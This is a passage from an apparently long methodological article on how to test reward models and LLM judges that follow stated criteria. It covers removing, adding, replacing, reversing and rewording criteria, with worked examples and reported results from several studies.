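2. The labels should be balanced. The first and second responses should win equally often, and so should the longer and shorter ones, or a model could beat 50% with a simple habit. Balancing the positions is not enough. Kim and colleagues had exactly as many "A" labels as "B" labels in their training data, yet Prometheus-2 scored 95.0% without the criterion on the test set they built in the same way. Ideally, each response should win under one criterion and lose under another.

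3. Some pairs should be ties. If every item has a winner, the test can't catch a model that finds a difference where the criterion supports none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on Omni-RewardBench when ties were included, scored 76.7% without them and 66.5% with them. Part of that drop is to be expected, because guessing among three answers is harder than guessing between two.

4. The criteria should not come from a model that has seen the answer. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write criteria for 1,000 comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website, first without knowing which response the user had preferred and then knowing it. All nine models scored higher with the second set, and the reward model that Pitis and colleagues had trained rose from 78.1% to 90.9%. Some of this gain may be legitimate, since a user's choice is evidence of what the user wanted. But a criterion written to justify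 a known winner can also describe that response so closely that the model only has to match the description. A milder version of this risk arises when the writer sees the responses but not the label, as with Zhou and Li's requests and the criteria that Jia and colleagues extracted. It may affect Omni-RewardBench too. *Omni-Reward* describes the criteria as based on the input, but its guidelines tell annotators to examine both responses before writing them. Writing criteria from the prompt alone avoids the problem. More of those criteria will fail to separate the responses, but the tester can use these cases as ties.

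## Removing, adding and replacing criteria while the right answer stays the same

Once a test has criteria that determine each winner, a tester can make those criteria worse and check whether the model still picks the winner. This is called criterion noising, and it changes only the criteria while keeping the prompt and the two responses the same. Jia and colleagues tested the reward models behind their leaderboard this way because visitors to the site may state too few preferences, irrelevant ones, or some that favour the losing response. They removed, added or replaced criteria in ways meant to keep the right answer the same, so that any drop in accuracy would come from the worse criteria.

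### From arena votes to labelled criteria

Jia and colleagues used the 10,794 LMArena comparisons. They kept English conversations from the site's creative and real-world categories, leaving out those that required technical accuracy and those in which the user rated both responses as bad. Users preferred the first response in 38.39% of the remaining comparisons and the second in 40.39%, and called the rest ties. The largest topic, creative writing and literature, had 1,979 comparisons.

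For each comparison, GPT-4o then wrote two lists of criteria, one that would explain a win for the first response and one for the second. The instructions ruled out details specific to the case, so a criterion could be "gives steps" but not "mentions a windowsill". About 52% of the criteria concern content, 26% style and 13% structure. Fewer than 1% concern logic, which is unsurprising for questions without a correct answer.

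Each comparison produces two test items, one for each response's list of criteria, and the correct verdict is the response the list was written for. Items whose list supports the user's original choice form the subset D+, and the rest form D−. If the annotator of the basil pair chose the step-by-step guide, the D+ item has criteria like "gives steps" and the D− item has criteria like "is concise".

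Jia and colleagues used about nine tenths of the data for training and held out two test sets. The topic split has 980 comparisons from eight narrow topics and tests a trained model on new subjects. The criterion split has 793 comparisons from three broad groups of criteria and tests it on new kinds of preference. They added noise only to the D− items, which judges find harder. An appendix table describes the noised sets as versions of D+, but its label counts match D−.

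### The three operations

Here, c is the list of criteria that supports the label, and c̄ is the list of criteria that were written for the other response and would reverse the label.

- Removal drops criteria from c at random.
- Addition puts in criteria from outside the clusters that c̄ covers.
- Replacement swaps some of the criteria in c for criteria from c̄.

The clusters come from BERTopic, an algorithm that turns each text into a vector representing its meaning and groups nearby vectors. "Is concise" and "gets straight to the point" should end up in the same cluster. If c̄ for the basil pair contains "gives steps" and "explains its reasons", addition can use "is grammatical" but not "has a numbered structure", which probably shares a cluster with "gives steps" and would favour the guide. Clustering is a way to keep out criteria that support the wrong response without anyone having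 to read all 95,511 criteria.

Jia and colleagues treat all criteria as equally important and write that they preserve the majority of the original list, so that the label cannot flip. They report the average number of criteria per item:

| Test set | Topic split | Criterion split |
|---|---|---|
| D−, unaltered | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| After removal | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| After addition | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| After replacement | 4.5 | 4.7 |

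The August 2025 paper appears to be the only version. It links to a GitHub repository and states that all data and code will be released under a non-commercial licence. The paper omits some settings needed to rebuild the noised sets, including how many criteria to replace in a list of a given length.

### Working the operations on the basil pair

In the D− item for the basil pair, the label is B, the response made up of two friendly sentences. The item's list might be "is concise", "avoids unnecessary detail", "gets straight to the point", "has a friendly tone" and "sounds conversational", all of which favour B.

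A simple measure of how strongly a list supports its label is the margin:

margin = (criteria for the label − criteria against it) / total number of criteria.

This is the weighted difference w·x from the discussion of mixed lists, with equal weights and a positive value favouring the labelled response.

| Operation | Resulting list | For | Against | Neutral | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the five criteria above | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
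| Removal | "is concise", "has a friendly tone" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Addition | the five, plus "is grammatical" and "cites case law" | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5/7, or 0.71 |
| Replacement | the first three, plus "gives steps" and "explains its reasons" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

After replacement, three criteria favour B and two favour A. If a model misreads one of the three as favouring A, A leads by three to two. B stays ahead if the model instead misreads one of the two that favour A. With the original list, the model would have to misread three criteria before A took the lead.

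Replacement also requires a model to weigh the whole list of criteria, because a model that follows "gives steps" alone will wrongly choose the guide. After removal or addition, a model can answer correctly by following any one relevant criterion.

The margin does not fully explain the results, because removal leaves it at 1.0 and yet every model that Jia and colleagues tested did worse after removal. One likely reason is that with a longer list, a model can misread some criteria and still choose the right response. For example, a model might read each relevant criterion correctly 90% of the time and otherwise take it to favour the wrong response. Suppose it also treats each neutral criterion as a coin flip, sides with the majority, and guesses if the vote is tied. If its mistakes are independent, it would be right 99% of the time with the original five criteria, 98% after the addition, 90%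 after the removal and 78% after the replacement.

Real mistakes are not independent. A model that misjudges which response "is concise" will probably misjudge which one "avoids unnecessary detail" too, so five criteria protect it less than this calculation suggests. The calculation is still useful for predicting that replacement should do the most damage, followed by removal and then addition.

### What the models scored

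The table shows the accuracy of four prompted judges and CRM-4B, a four-billion-parameter pairwise "customizable reward model" (CRM) that Jia and colleagues trained from Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Split | D− | Removal | Addition | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | topic | 89.3% | 83.5% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| | criterion | 88.2% | 81.6% | 80.7% | 71.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | topic | 83.3% | 74.8% | 75.1% | 63.8% |
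| | criterion | 82.5% | 71.8% | 72.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | topic | 85.2% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 74.3% |
| | criterion | 81.5% | 75.9% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | topic | 78.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 67.9% |
| | criterion | 73.5% | 66.2% | 64.6% | 57.8% |
| CRM-4B | topic | 97.5% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| | criterion | 97.0% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 90.5% |

Replacement lowered scores the most, as expected from the margin. GPT-4.1's score fell by 17.2 points on the topic split and 16.7 on the criterion split, more than twice the drop from either removal or addition. Replacement was strictly the worst operation for every model with more than a billion parameters except a smaller CRM, which scored 87.7% on the topic split after both removal and replacement. The two models with 0.6 billion parameters don't follow the pattern, but some of their scores were close to 50% before any noise.

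The prediction about removal and addition holds only for the trained models. CRM-4B lost 3.4 points after removal and 1.6 after addition on the topic split, and the CRMs with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also lost more after removal than after addition on both splits. Neither change was consistently worse for the prompted judges. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse after addition on both splits, but differences of about a point mean little here because, with 980 items, a score of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 points either way.

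CRM-4B is clearly the most accurate model in the table, and its training data included lists noised in the same three ways. Whether it is also the least sensitive to noise depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the relative growth in errors. On the topic split, replacement lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points and GPT-4.1's by 17.2. But both models' error rates grew by a factor of 2.6, from 2.5% to 6.5% for CRM-4B and from 10.7% to 27.9% for GPT-4.1. On the criterion split, CRM-4B's errors grew by a factor of 3.2 and GPT-4.1's by 2.4. CRM-4B is by far the better choice for a developer who cares about the total number of wrong verdicts, but these figures don't show that training made conflicting criteria harmless.

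The drops could also come from the models' default preferences, because the noised items are all from D−, where the label is the response the user rejected. Models often prefer the other response by default. Without any criteria, Qwen3-4B picked the D− label only 40.5% of the time on the topic split. Any operation that weakens the list gives this default more influence, and replacement also adds the reasons GPT-4o had found for preferring the response the user chose. Noising the D+ items in the same way would help separate the two causes. A similar drop in accuracy there would suggest that the models have trouble with the lists themselves, while little change would make the default preference the better explanation.

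To save computation, Jia and colleagues also showed each pair in only one order and relied on the nearly even split of labels (514 to 466 in the topic set). That split stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the first response, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts depended on position, which running every item in both orders would do.

### Whether the label is still right after the change

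The noised scores mean little if the operations changed the right answer. Removal is the least worrying case, although the lists kept an average of 1.9 of 4.5 criteria (42%), not the majority as described. If every criterion in the original list favours B, the remaining criteria also favour B, so the label stays correct however many are removed.

However, GPT-4o had to explain a possible win for B with a list of criteria, and a list can do that even if one or two of its criteria are weak. The lists average fewer than two criteria after removal, so some must have kept at most one. If the only criterion left is "has a friendly tone" and the guide is just as friendly, the correct verdict is a tie and the label is wrong.

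Labeling each criterion separately, as Xiong and colleagues did, lets a tester recompute the overall label after any change to the list of criteria. Their format allows only two verdicts per criterion, but a noising test would need a third for criteria that do not distinguish between the responses. Reporting accuracy by the number of criteria left would also help.

The mismatch over removal is a reason to doubt replacement as well. Replacement leaves the average list length unchanged however many criteria it swaps, so the average can't confirm that most of the original criteria stayed. If the operation had replaced three of the five basil criteria, the margin would be −0.2 and the label would be wrong. This probably did not happen often, because a version of CRM-4B that had never trained on noised lists still scored 89.5% on the topic split's replacement set, which would be hard to do if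 many of the labels were wrong. Publishing the number of replaced criteria for each item would show whether most of the original ones stayed.

#### Added criteria that favour a side

Jia and colleagues call the added criteria "extraneous", but the cluster rule does not guarantee that they are neutral. It excludes only the kinds of advantage that appear in c̄, which GPT-4o wrote. "Warns about common mistakes" could favour the basil guide even if nothing like it appears in c̄. The rule also permits criteria from the clusters that c covers, such as "is brief", which would repeat what the list already contains.

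The margin falls to 3/7, or 0.43, if both criteria added to the five-criterion list favour A, and stays at 1.0 if both favour B. Under equal weights, the label stays the same in both cases, but the score no longer measures only how well a model ignores irrelevant criteria. GPT-4.1's 7.1-point drop on the topic split could come from giving weight to irrelevant criteria, or from correctly noticing that some of the added criteria favour the other response.

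A tester can screen criteria before adding them, using a method from *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), which compares pieces of computer code. A language-model judge compares two responses on one criterion at a time and answers A, B, tie or "insufficient" (the evidence does not allow a verdict). The judge then repeats the comparison with the responses swapped, and the method discards any criterion on which the verdict changes. The tester would add only the criteria on which the judge finds a tie in both orders.

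This screen will let some mistakes through. Li and colleagues treat a tie as a possible sign that the criterion is too coarse, and have a model split it into at most two narrower ones. For example, the basil pair might tie on "is well organised" but would not tie on "numbers its steps". Their full method raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human preferences about code from 60.4% to 66.3%, so the judge still disagreed with them about a third of the time. People should therefore check at least a sample of the criteria that pass.

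Another check is to edit a response so that it meets or breaks the criterion, and see whether a judge then likes it more or less. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses such edits to decide whether a criterion belongs in a rubric, and gives an example of how a single edit can mislead. The proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps before the answer to a multiple-choice question. Editing one response to break the criterion removed its whole justification, so the judge preferred the original. Another response already justified the answer in one step, and splitting that step in two did not improve it. The number of steps was therefore irrelevant, and the first edit had made the response worse by removing the justification. Testers who rely on edits should try both breaking and meeting the criterion.

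#### Equal weights

Replacing criteria depends most on the assumption that all criteria count equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this assumption can lead to the wrong winner. In the first example, a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to one that gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, because the minor criteria together outweigh the essential one. In the second, a response that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours loses to one whose single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

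Both problems can reverse the label in the basil example. After replacement, the three criteria favouring B ("is concise", "avoids unnecessary detail" and "gets straight to the point") all describe brevity. If brevity counts once, A wins by two criteria to one. Such overlap is probably common in the real lists, since "direct", "straightforward", "to-the-point", "concise" and "succinct" are among the most frequent adjectives in GPT-4o's style criteria.

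Weighting the criteria by importance has a similar effect. If "gives steps" counts r times as much as each of the other four criteria, A has a total weight of r + 1 and B has 3, so B wins only if r is below 2. A user who cares more than twice as much about steps as about any other criterion would be right to choose A, the guide.

Yang and colleagues offer a way to estimate such weights. For every two criteria, a language model states which matters more for the request, once in each order. If both answers agree, the more important criterion gets a fixed ratio α over the other, and otherwise the ratio is 1. The ratios form a matrix M, and the weights w are the solution of

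Mw = λw

for the largest possible λ, scaled so that they add up to 1. When the comparisons are fully consistent, the weights reproduce every ratio exactly. With α = 3, and with "gives steps" more important than the other four, which are equal among themselves, the weights are 3/7 for "gives steps" and 1/7 for each of the rest. A then wins by 4/7 to 3/7.

Comparing five criteria this way takes 20 queries. The answers can also contradict each other, as when the model ranks steps above concision, concision above friendliness, and friendliness above steps. The method measures how inconsistent the matrix is and asks the model to reconsider if the inconsistency exceeds a threshold. On six preference benchmarks, the resulting weights predicted the preferred response better than equal weights did.

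These weights are still a language model's opinion of what matters for a request, and the user of a personalised leaderboard may not share it. For a noising test, the simplest fix is to state in the prompt that all criteria count equally. The replacement label then follows from the instructions. If the judges had no such rule, some of GPT-4.1's errors after replacement may have been reasonable verdicts under different weights.

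A stricter alternative is the Pareto rule, which needs no weights because no criterion may favour the losing response. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, applied it to 842 instructions with human verdicts on each constraint, such as a word limit. They did not rank responses by the share of constraints met, because a response could then win while breaking a constraint that the loser had kept. Annotators then removed pairs that were still doubtful, such as those where both responses broke a constraint but the supposed loser broke it less badly. That left 71.2% of the pairs.

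Under this rule, the labels remain valid after removal and after a truly neutral addition. Replacement leaves no winner, because each response has some criteria in its favour. A tester using this rule would have to score replaced lists on whether the model declines to choose, which is quite different from what Jia and colleagues' replacement accuracy measures.

### Whether the noised lists resemble the ones in use

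GPT-4o had seen both responses when it wrote the criteria, so its original lists fit the pair unusually well. The noised lists share this advantage, because even when removal leaves only two criteria, GPT-4o wrote both for this pair.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, had Qwen3-8B write a rubric from the prompt alone, without seeing the responses, and then judge with it. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was 50.63%, compared with 57.04% without a rubric. In a sample of the failures that a second model sorted by cause, the rubric lacked a needed criterion in 34.2% of cases and was misaligned or too rigid in another 24.1%. A rubric that omits the decisive difference between the responses is a more serious problem than a good rubric with a few items missing. However, the drop in accuracy is not directly comparable with those in the noised sets,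 because the labels on RewardBench 2 record which response is better overall.

A tester can fix this by building a second set of items whose criteria come only from the prompt or from preferences users stated in advance, and having people decide what each criterion implies for the pair. This set should also include dislikes, such as "no bullet points", because GPT-4o's criteria are all positive. The tester can then report results for the two sets side by side.

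#### Lists with nothing relevant in them

The most serious gap is that no noised set consists only of irrelevant criteria. Addition keeps all the original criteria, and removal is meant to keep some of them. But a leaderboard that applies one stated preference to every question will regularly produce pairs for which the whole list is irrelevant. CRM-4B's 95.9% after addition shows that it can find the relevant criteria among a couple of extra ones, but not how it behaves when no criteria are relevant.

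People can build this missing set fairly easily, because they seem to agree on whether a preference applies to a request. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a remembered preference should guide an answer, two annotators judged 400 situations without seeing the original labels. They agreed on whether the preference applied in 99.25% of them, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.985. These situations were constructed, so real requests will contain more borderline cases.

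Kappa alone can be a misleading measure of whether annotators agree on relevance, as another check in *PairPref* shows. When the two annotators reviewed 200 pairs of situations, one accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was 0, because chance alone would produce that much agreement when nearly every answer is the same. A tester who asks annotators to confirm a list of criteria already believed to be irrelevant will run into the same problem, and should mix in some relevant ones.

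For the basil pair, the procedure would be to draw criteria from unrelated prompts, such as "cites case law" and "keeps a regular rhyme scheme". Annotators would read the prompt and judge whether each criterion applies, then read both responses and confirm that neither has an advantage. This second step catches criteria like "is grammatical", which apply but don't distinguish the two responses. The margin of the finished list is 0. The label is a tie, or the better response overall if the prompt includes that fallback rule.

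#### Room for a tie

Jia and colleagues' models could not have produced the first of those answers, because their labels are either 0 or 1 and every comparison produces one item for each response. Yet users had called 21.22% of the original comparisons a tie.

Evidence from online shopping suggests that forcing a judge to choose can hide many ties. For *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a system that ranks products for a search query, three language models each compared 23,000 pairs of products in both orders and could declare a tie. All three declared a tie on 12,350 pairs, or 54%. They named different winners on only 139 pairs. A judge without a tie option would have had to name a winner for each of those 12,350 pairs, and its output would not have distinguished these winners from the rest. The share of ties among chatbot responses may be quite different, but it is unlikely to be negligible when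 the criterion is irrelevant.

For a prompted judge, the fix is to reword the prompt. A judge prompt published with *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) contains instructions to choose "TIE" if both responses follow the given principles about equally well, not to invent extra criteria, and not to reward style, length or eloquence unless a principle requires it. A trained reward model needs a third output for ties and training pairs labelled as ties, which the lists containing only irrelevant criteria could supply. Comparisons that users called ties are less suitable, because a user can find two responses equally good overall even when one is clearly more concise.

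## Reversed, nonsensical and reworded criteria

Jia and colleagues' noised lists test only whether a verdict stays the same when it should. Several groups have tested whether the verdict changes when it should by reversing the criterion, for example from "is concise" to "is detailed", or by making it nonsensical. Some also reworded the criterion without changing its meaning, which tests whether the same model keeps its verdict when it should.

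### Swapping the request

An early test of this kind changed the user's request instead of a criterion. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Contrast Instructions, a benchmark of paired requests that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first user asks what RAM stands for and the second asks what ROM stands for. A reward model should score "random access memory" above "read-only memory" as an answer to the RAM question. It should also score "random access memory" higher as an answer to the RAM question than to the ROM question.

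Reward models built on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% on the first task and 49.4% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on a random sample, scored 82.8% and 81.7%. The researchers missed nearly a fifth of the items, so some probably have no clear answer, but the models had learned almost nothing about which response belonged to which request.

The second figure is weaker evidence than the first. Bradley-Terry training only compares responses to the same request, so adding any amount g(q) to every score for request q leaves the training loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't teach the model whether a score under the RAM question should be higher than one under the ROM question. The same is true of criteria, so a tester should compare which response wins under each criterion, not how one response's score changes between criteria.

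### Nonsense and negative criteria

Pitis and colleagues added two strange criteria to 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and to Preference Bench. The nonsense criterion called for random ratings and had an ideal score of 50%. The negative criterion described a search for bad examples, where poor responses should get higher ratings, so lower agreement with the original labels was better. The table shows agreement for five of the nine models with each criterion and with none.

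| Model | Arena: none | Arena: nonsense | Arena: negative | Pref. Bench: none | Pref. Bench: nonsense | Pref. Bench: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 88.8% | 59.7% | 46.7% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 70.6% | 68.5% | 61.8% | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7% | 54.3% | 69.8% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% |
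| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

On Chatbot Arena, UltraRM, a now outdated reward model, agreed with the labels 72% of the time under both criteria, only five percentage points less than with no criterion. It mostly kept to its default preference regardless of the criterion.

Llama 3 70B Instruct also failed, but in the other direction, with a score of 28.9%. Random verdicts would favour neither response, but this model picked the one labelled worse 71% of the time. The likely reason is that the criterion contains two conflicting instructions. Asking for a nonsensical response favours the worse one, while asking for a random rating favours neither. The model scored almost the same under the negative criterion (30.8%), which suggests that it followed the first instruction and ignored the second.

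A score of 50% also doesn't prove that a model judged at random. A model that always picks the shorter response would score 50% if shorter responses won half the time, even though its verdicts would be predictable. GPT-4 Turbo's 50% could also have come from ties, because it rated each response separately from 1 to 10 and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random. If it had given every response the lowest rating, the random tie-breaking alone would have produced 50%. To tell these cases apart, a tester can count the ties, repeat the run, and check whether the verdicts follow length, position or the choices the model makes when given no criterion.

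Under the negative criterion, a model should ideally reverse every verdict it gives without a criterion, which would leave most models with a score above zero. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 72.0% of the Arena labels without a criterion, so its ideal score was 28.0%. It scored 39.3%, about 11 points higher. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on Preference Bench fell only slightly, from 88.3% to 86.5%.

### Numbers that mean the opposite

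The negative criterion also changed two things at once, reversing which response was better and requiring high numbers for poor work. A judge might apply the first change correctly and still give poor responses low numbers, because low numbers usually mean poor work.

This habit persists in newer models. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same but reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted the scores back and compared them with scores from the normal scale. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, and in 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale caused more disagreement than running the normal scale twice.

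The second normal run shows how much of the disagreement between the normal and reversed scales is ordinary variation. On a set of article summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score under both scales 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. Between the two normal runs, Gemma-4-31B repeated its scores 97.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

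### Testing current judges in both directions

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both requirements on the same judges. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, which served as the criterion, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

The researchers tested whether a judge's verdicts change with the strictness of the policy by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, they changed "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". They also tested whether verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes, by rearranging the policy's syntax, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the original meaning. The researchers also ran the identical prompt three times to measure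 how often a judge's verdict varied between runs.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Verdicts changed by rewording, beyond reruns | Disagreement between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

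Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should, so these judges do use the policy. A higher figure in the first column is not necessarily better, because some conduct is unsafe under both policies.

Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones and cannot tell them apart. Even Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict more than four times as often for the lenient policy as for a rewording, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no sensitivity to rewording beyond its normal variation. The smaller judges, however, are sensitive to wording. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond what reruns would explain, and for all four smaller judges the effect of rewording persisted on clear-cut cases. Gemini 3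 Flash also returned many malformed answers after rewording, and counting those as changed verdicts would raise its figure from 7.6% to 26.6%.

### The trouble with "not"

The simplest way to reverse a criterion is to insert "not", but some judges misread negation. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote each rule for emotional-support conversations in an affirmative form and a negated form with the same meaning. They tested six low-cost judges with reasoning off or at its lowest level. The judges gave the two forms different verdicts, at least one of them wrong, in 12.1% of cases with English rules and 14.1% with Korean rules.

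In one case, the affirmative rule was that the counsellor should summarise the conversation in the final turn. The negated Korean version was that the counsellor does not finish that turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but it applied the negated rule backwards and judged this a violation.

Some judges contradicted themselves far more often than others. On a set of short constructed conversations, which also included rules with conditions and exceptions, GPT-5.4 nano contradicted itself on 24.3% of equivalent Korean pairs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 3.8%. Part of GPT-5.4 nano's figure is ordinary variation, since it was also the least consistent when it judged the same prompt repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that ran with reasoning, never contradicted itself on the affirmative and negated English rules in this set. Claude wrote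 all the test materials, which may have helped the Claude judges.

The negated rule in the example contains a double negative, "does not finish without", so reversing a criterion with a single "not" may cause fewer errors. Still, if a judge keeps its verdict after a tester inserts "not", the tester can't tell whether the judge ignored the criterion or misread the negation.

### Reversing medical criteria

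In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations, each with one response from Gemma-7B and one from Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B wrote a reversed version of each criterion, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether responses met the original criterion and whether they met the reversed one.

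The researchers expected every verdict to flip. Only 16.8% did so for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's, and they concluded that the judge is largely insensitive to the criterion. But the verdicts that stayed the same were nearly all of one kind:

| Verdict on original and reversed criterion | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Met one and failed the other | 16.8% | 32.2% |
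| Met both | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Failed both | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Failing both can be the correct verdict. Suppose the criterion is about how often to water basil:

| Response | "Recommends daily watering" | "Recommends weekly watering" | "Does not recommend daily watering" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends daily watering | met | failed | failed |
| Recommends weekly watering | failed | met | met |
| Does not mention watering | failed | failed | met |

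The second criterion opposes the first, but a response that never mentions watering fails both. Only an exact negation of the first, such as the third criterion, guarantees that a correct pass-or-fail verdict will flip, because every response meets one of the two and fails the other.

The same problem could easily arise in HealthBench. Bagaria and colleagues show a criterion that requires a response to name a suitable second drug for high blood pressure and the correct starting dose. If the reversed version required an incorrect dose, a response that named no drug would fail both the original criterion and the reversed one.

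The totals show that many of the reversals were not exact negations, or that the judge was far too strict, or both. With exact negations, a response meets exactly one criterion in each pair, so half of all verdicts should be "met". The table's totals are 9% for Gemma's responses and 19% for Llama's. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversals by hand to confirm that each reversed the intended meaning. That check would not exclude pairs like daily and weekly watering, which are opposites in the ordinary sense.

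A second test also suggests that the judge was weak. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one response meant to meet it and one meant to break it. In 493 cases, the judge gave the expected verdict on both responses 37.7% of the time and the opposite verdict on both 17.8% of the time. It passed 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to break it. Some responses may not have turned out as intended, but a gap of about 20 points is small for such a direct contrast.

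The wording of the criteria may also have contributed. Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the response, and they reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. But words such as "not" and "fails" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as failed. If such words make the judge more likely to answer "failed", adding them to reverse a criterion would produce more double failures. A paraphrase that added a negation but kept the meaning would have tested this.

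The 16.8% and 32.2% therefore do not measure how often the judge used the criterion correctly. Its clearest errors were on the few responses it passed under both versions. Someone would have to read the responses that failed under both versions to decide which verdicts were wrong. Even a corrected figure would not describe the judges that Weng and colleagues tested, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024.

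### Editing one criterion and measuring the shift

In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a better-controlled design to study their own reward model, LatentGRM-8B. LatentGRM replaces the written reasoning of other generative reward models with a much shorter sequence of numerical vectors, and the researchers tested whether changing the criterion still affected the outcome.

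They started from 400 response pairs from the original RewardBench, each with a rubric of several criteria. For each pair, they made two new rubrics by editing a single criterion. One edit paraphrased the criterion, and the other changed its meaning so that it favoured a particular response. In one example, the user asks for the name of Superman's creator. One response is a single sentence, and the other adds the character's publishing history. The original criterion favours concision, the paraphrase favours brevity, and the altered version favours details beyond the minimum.

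The language model GLM-5.2 wrote the edits and decided which response each altered criterion favoured. In a separate call, it made that decision again and checked that the paraphrase kept the meaning and that the other edit changed only the selected criterion. Neither call included the benchmark's labels or LatentGRM's verdicts. The researchers kept the 398 pairs for which the two calls agreed and ran each in both response orders. The main weakness is that the same model wrote and checked the edits, so it may have repeated its own misreadings.

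This design avoids the problem with the HealthBench reversals, even though "is detailed" is not the exact negation of "is concise". LatentGRM compares two responses, so the comparison depends on which one better meets the altered criterion. GLM-5.2 identified that response for every pair.

#### From log-odds to odds

Yuan and colleagues measured how far the preference moved instead of counting flips. If p is the model's probability that the favoured response wins, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Changing the criterion's meaning raised the log-odds of the favoured response by 4.58 on average. To convert this into an odds ratio, we take the exponential:

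e^4.58 ≈ 97.5.

The odds in favour of that response became about 97 times as high. How much this changes the probability depends on where it started:

| Probability before the edit | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 97.5 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 5.13 | 83.7% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.98 | 49.6% |

A shift of this size would reverse all but the most confident verdicts. However, the average alone does not show how many verdicts changed, because it would also be 4.58 if half the pairs shifted by 9.16 and the other half did not shift at all.

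The paraphrases had a much smaller effect by the end of the model's reasoning, so most of the shift came from the meaning of the criterion. The researchers then took the vectors LatentGRM had produced under the altered rubric and inserted them after a prompt containing the original rubric. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, an odds ratio of about 15.6. The vectors therefore carried information about the altered criterion even when it was no longer in the prompt.

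When a rubric contains several criteria, measuring the shift in log-odds is better than checking only whether the verdict flips, because changing one criterion should not always flip it. Suppose the rubric for the basil pair is "gives steps", "explains its reasons" and "is concise", all weighted equally. The guide wins by two criteria to one. Changing "is concise" to "is detailed" makes all three favour the guide, so the verdict should stay the same and the preference for the guide should grow. Changing only "gives steps" to "does not give steps" leaves two criteria favouring the two friendly sentences, so the verdict should flip. Requiring a flip in both cases would penalise a correct model, whereas the log-odds should always move towards the response that the changed criterion now favours.

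### Writing and checking a reversal

The following procedure combines the strengths of these designs, with "gives steps" and the basil pair as the example.

1. **Start with a criterion that separates the responses.** The guide gives steps and the two sentences do not, so the guide wins under the original criterion and loses under its negation.

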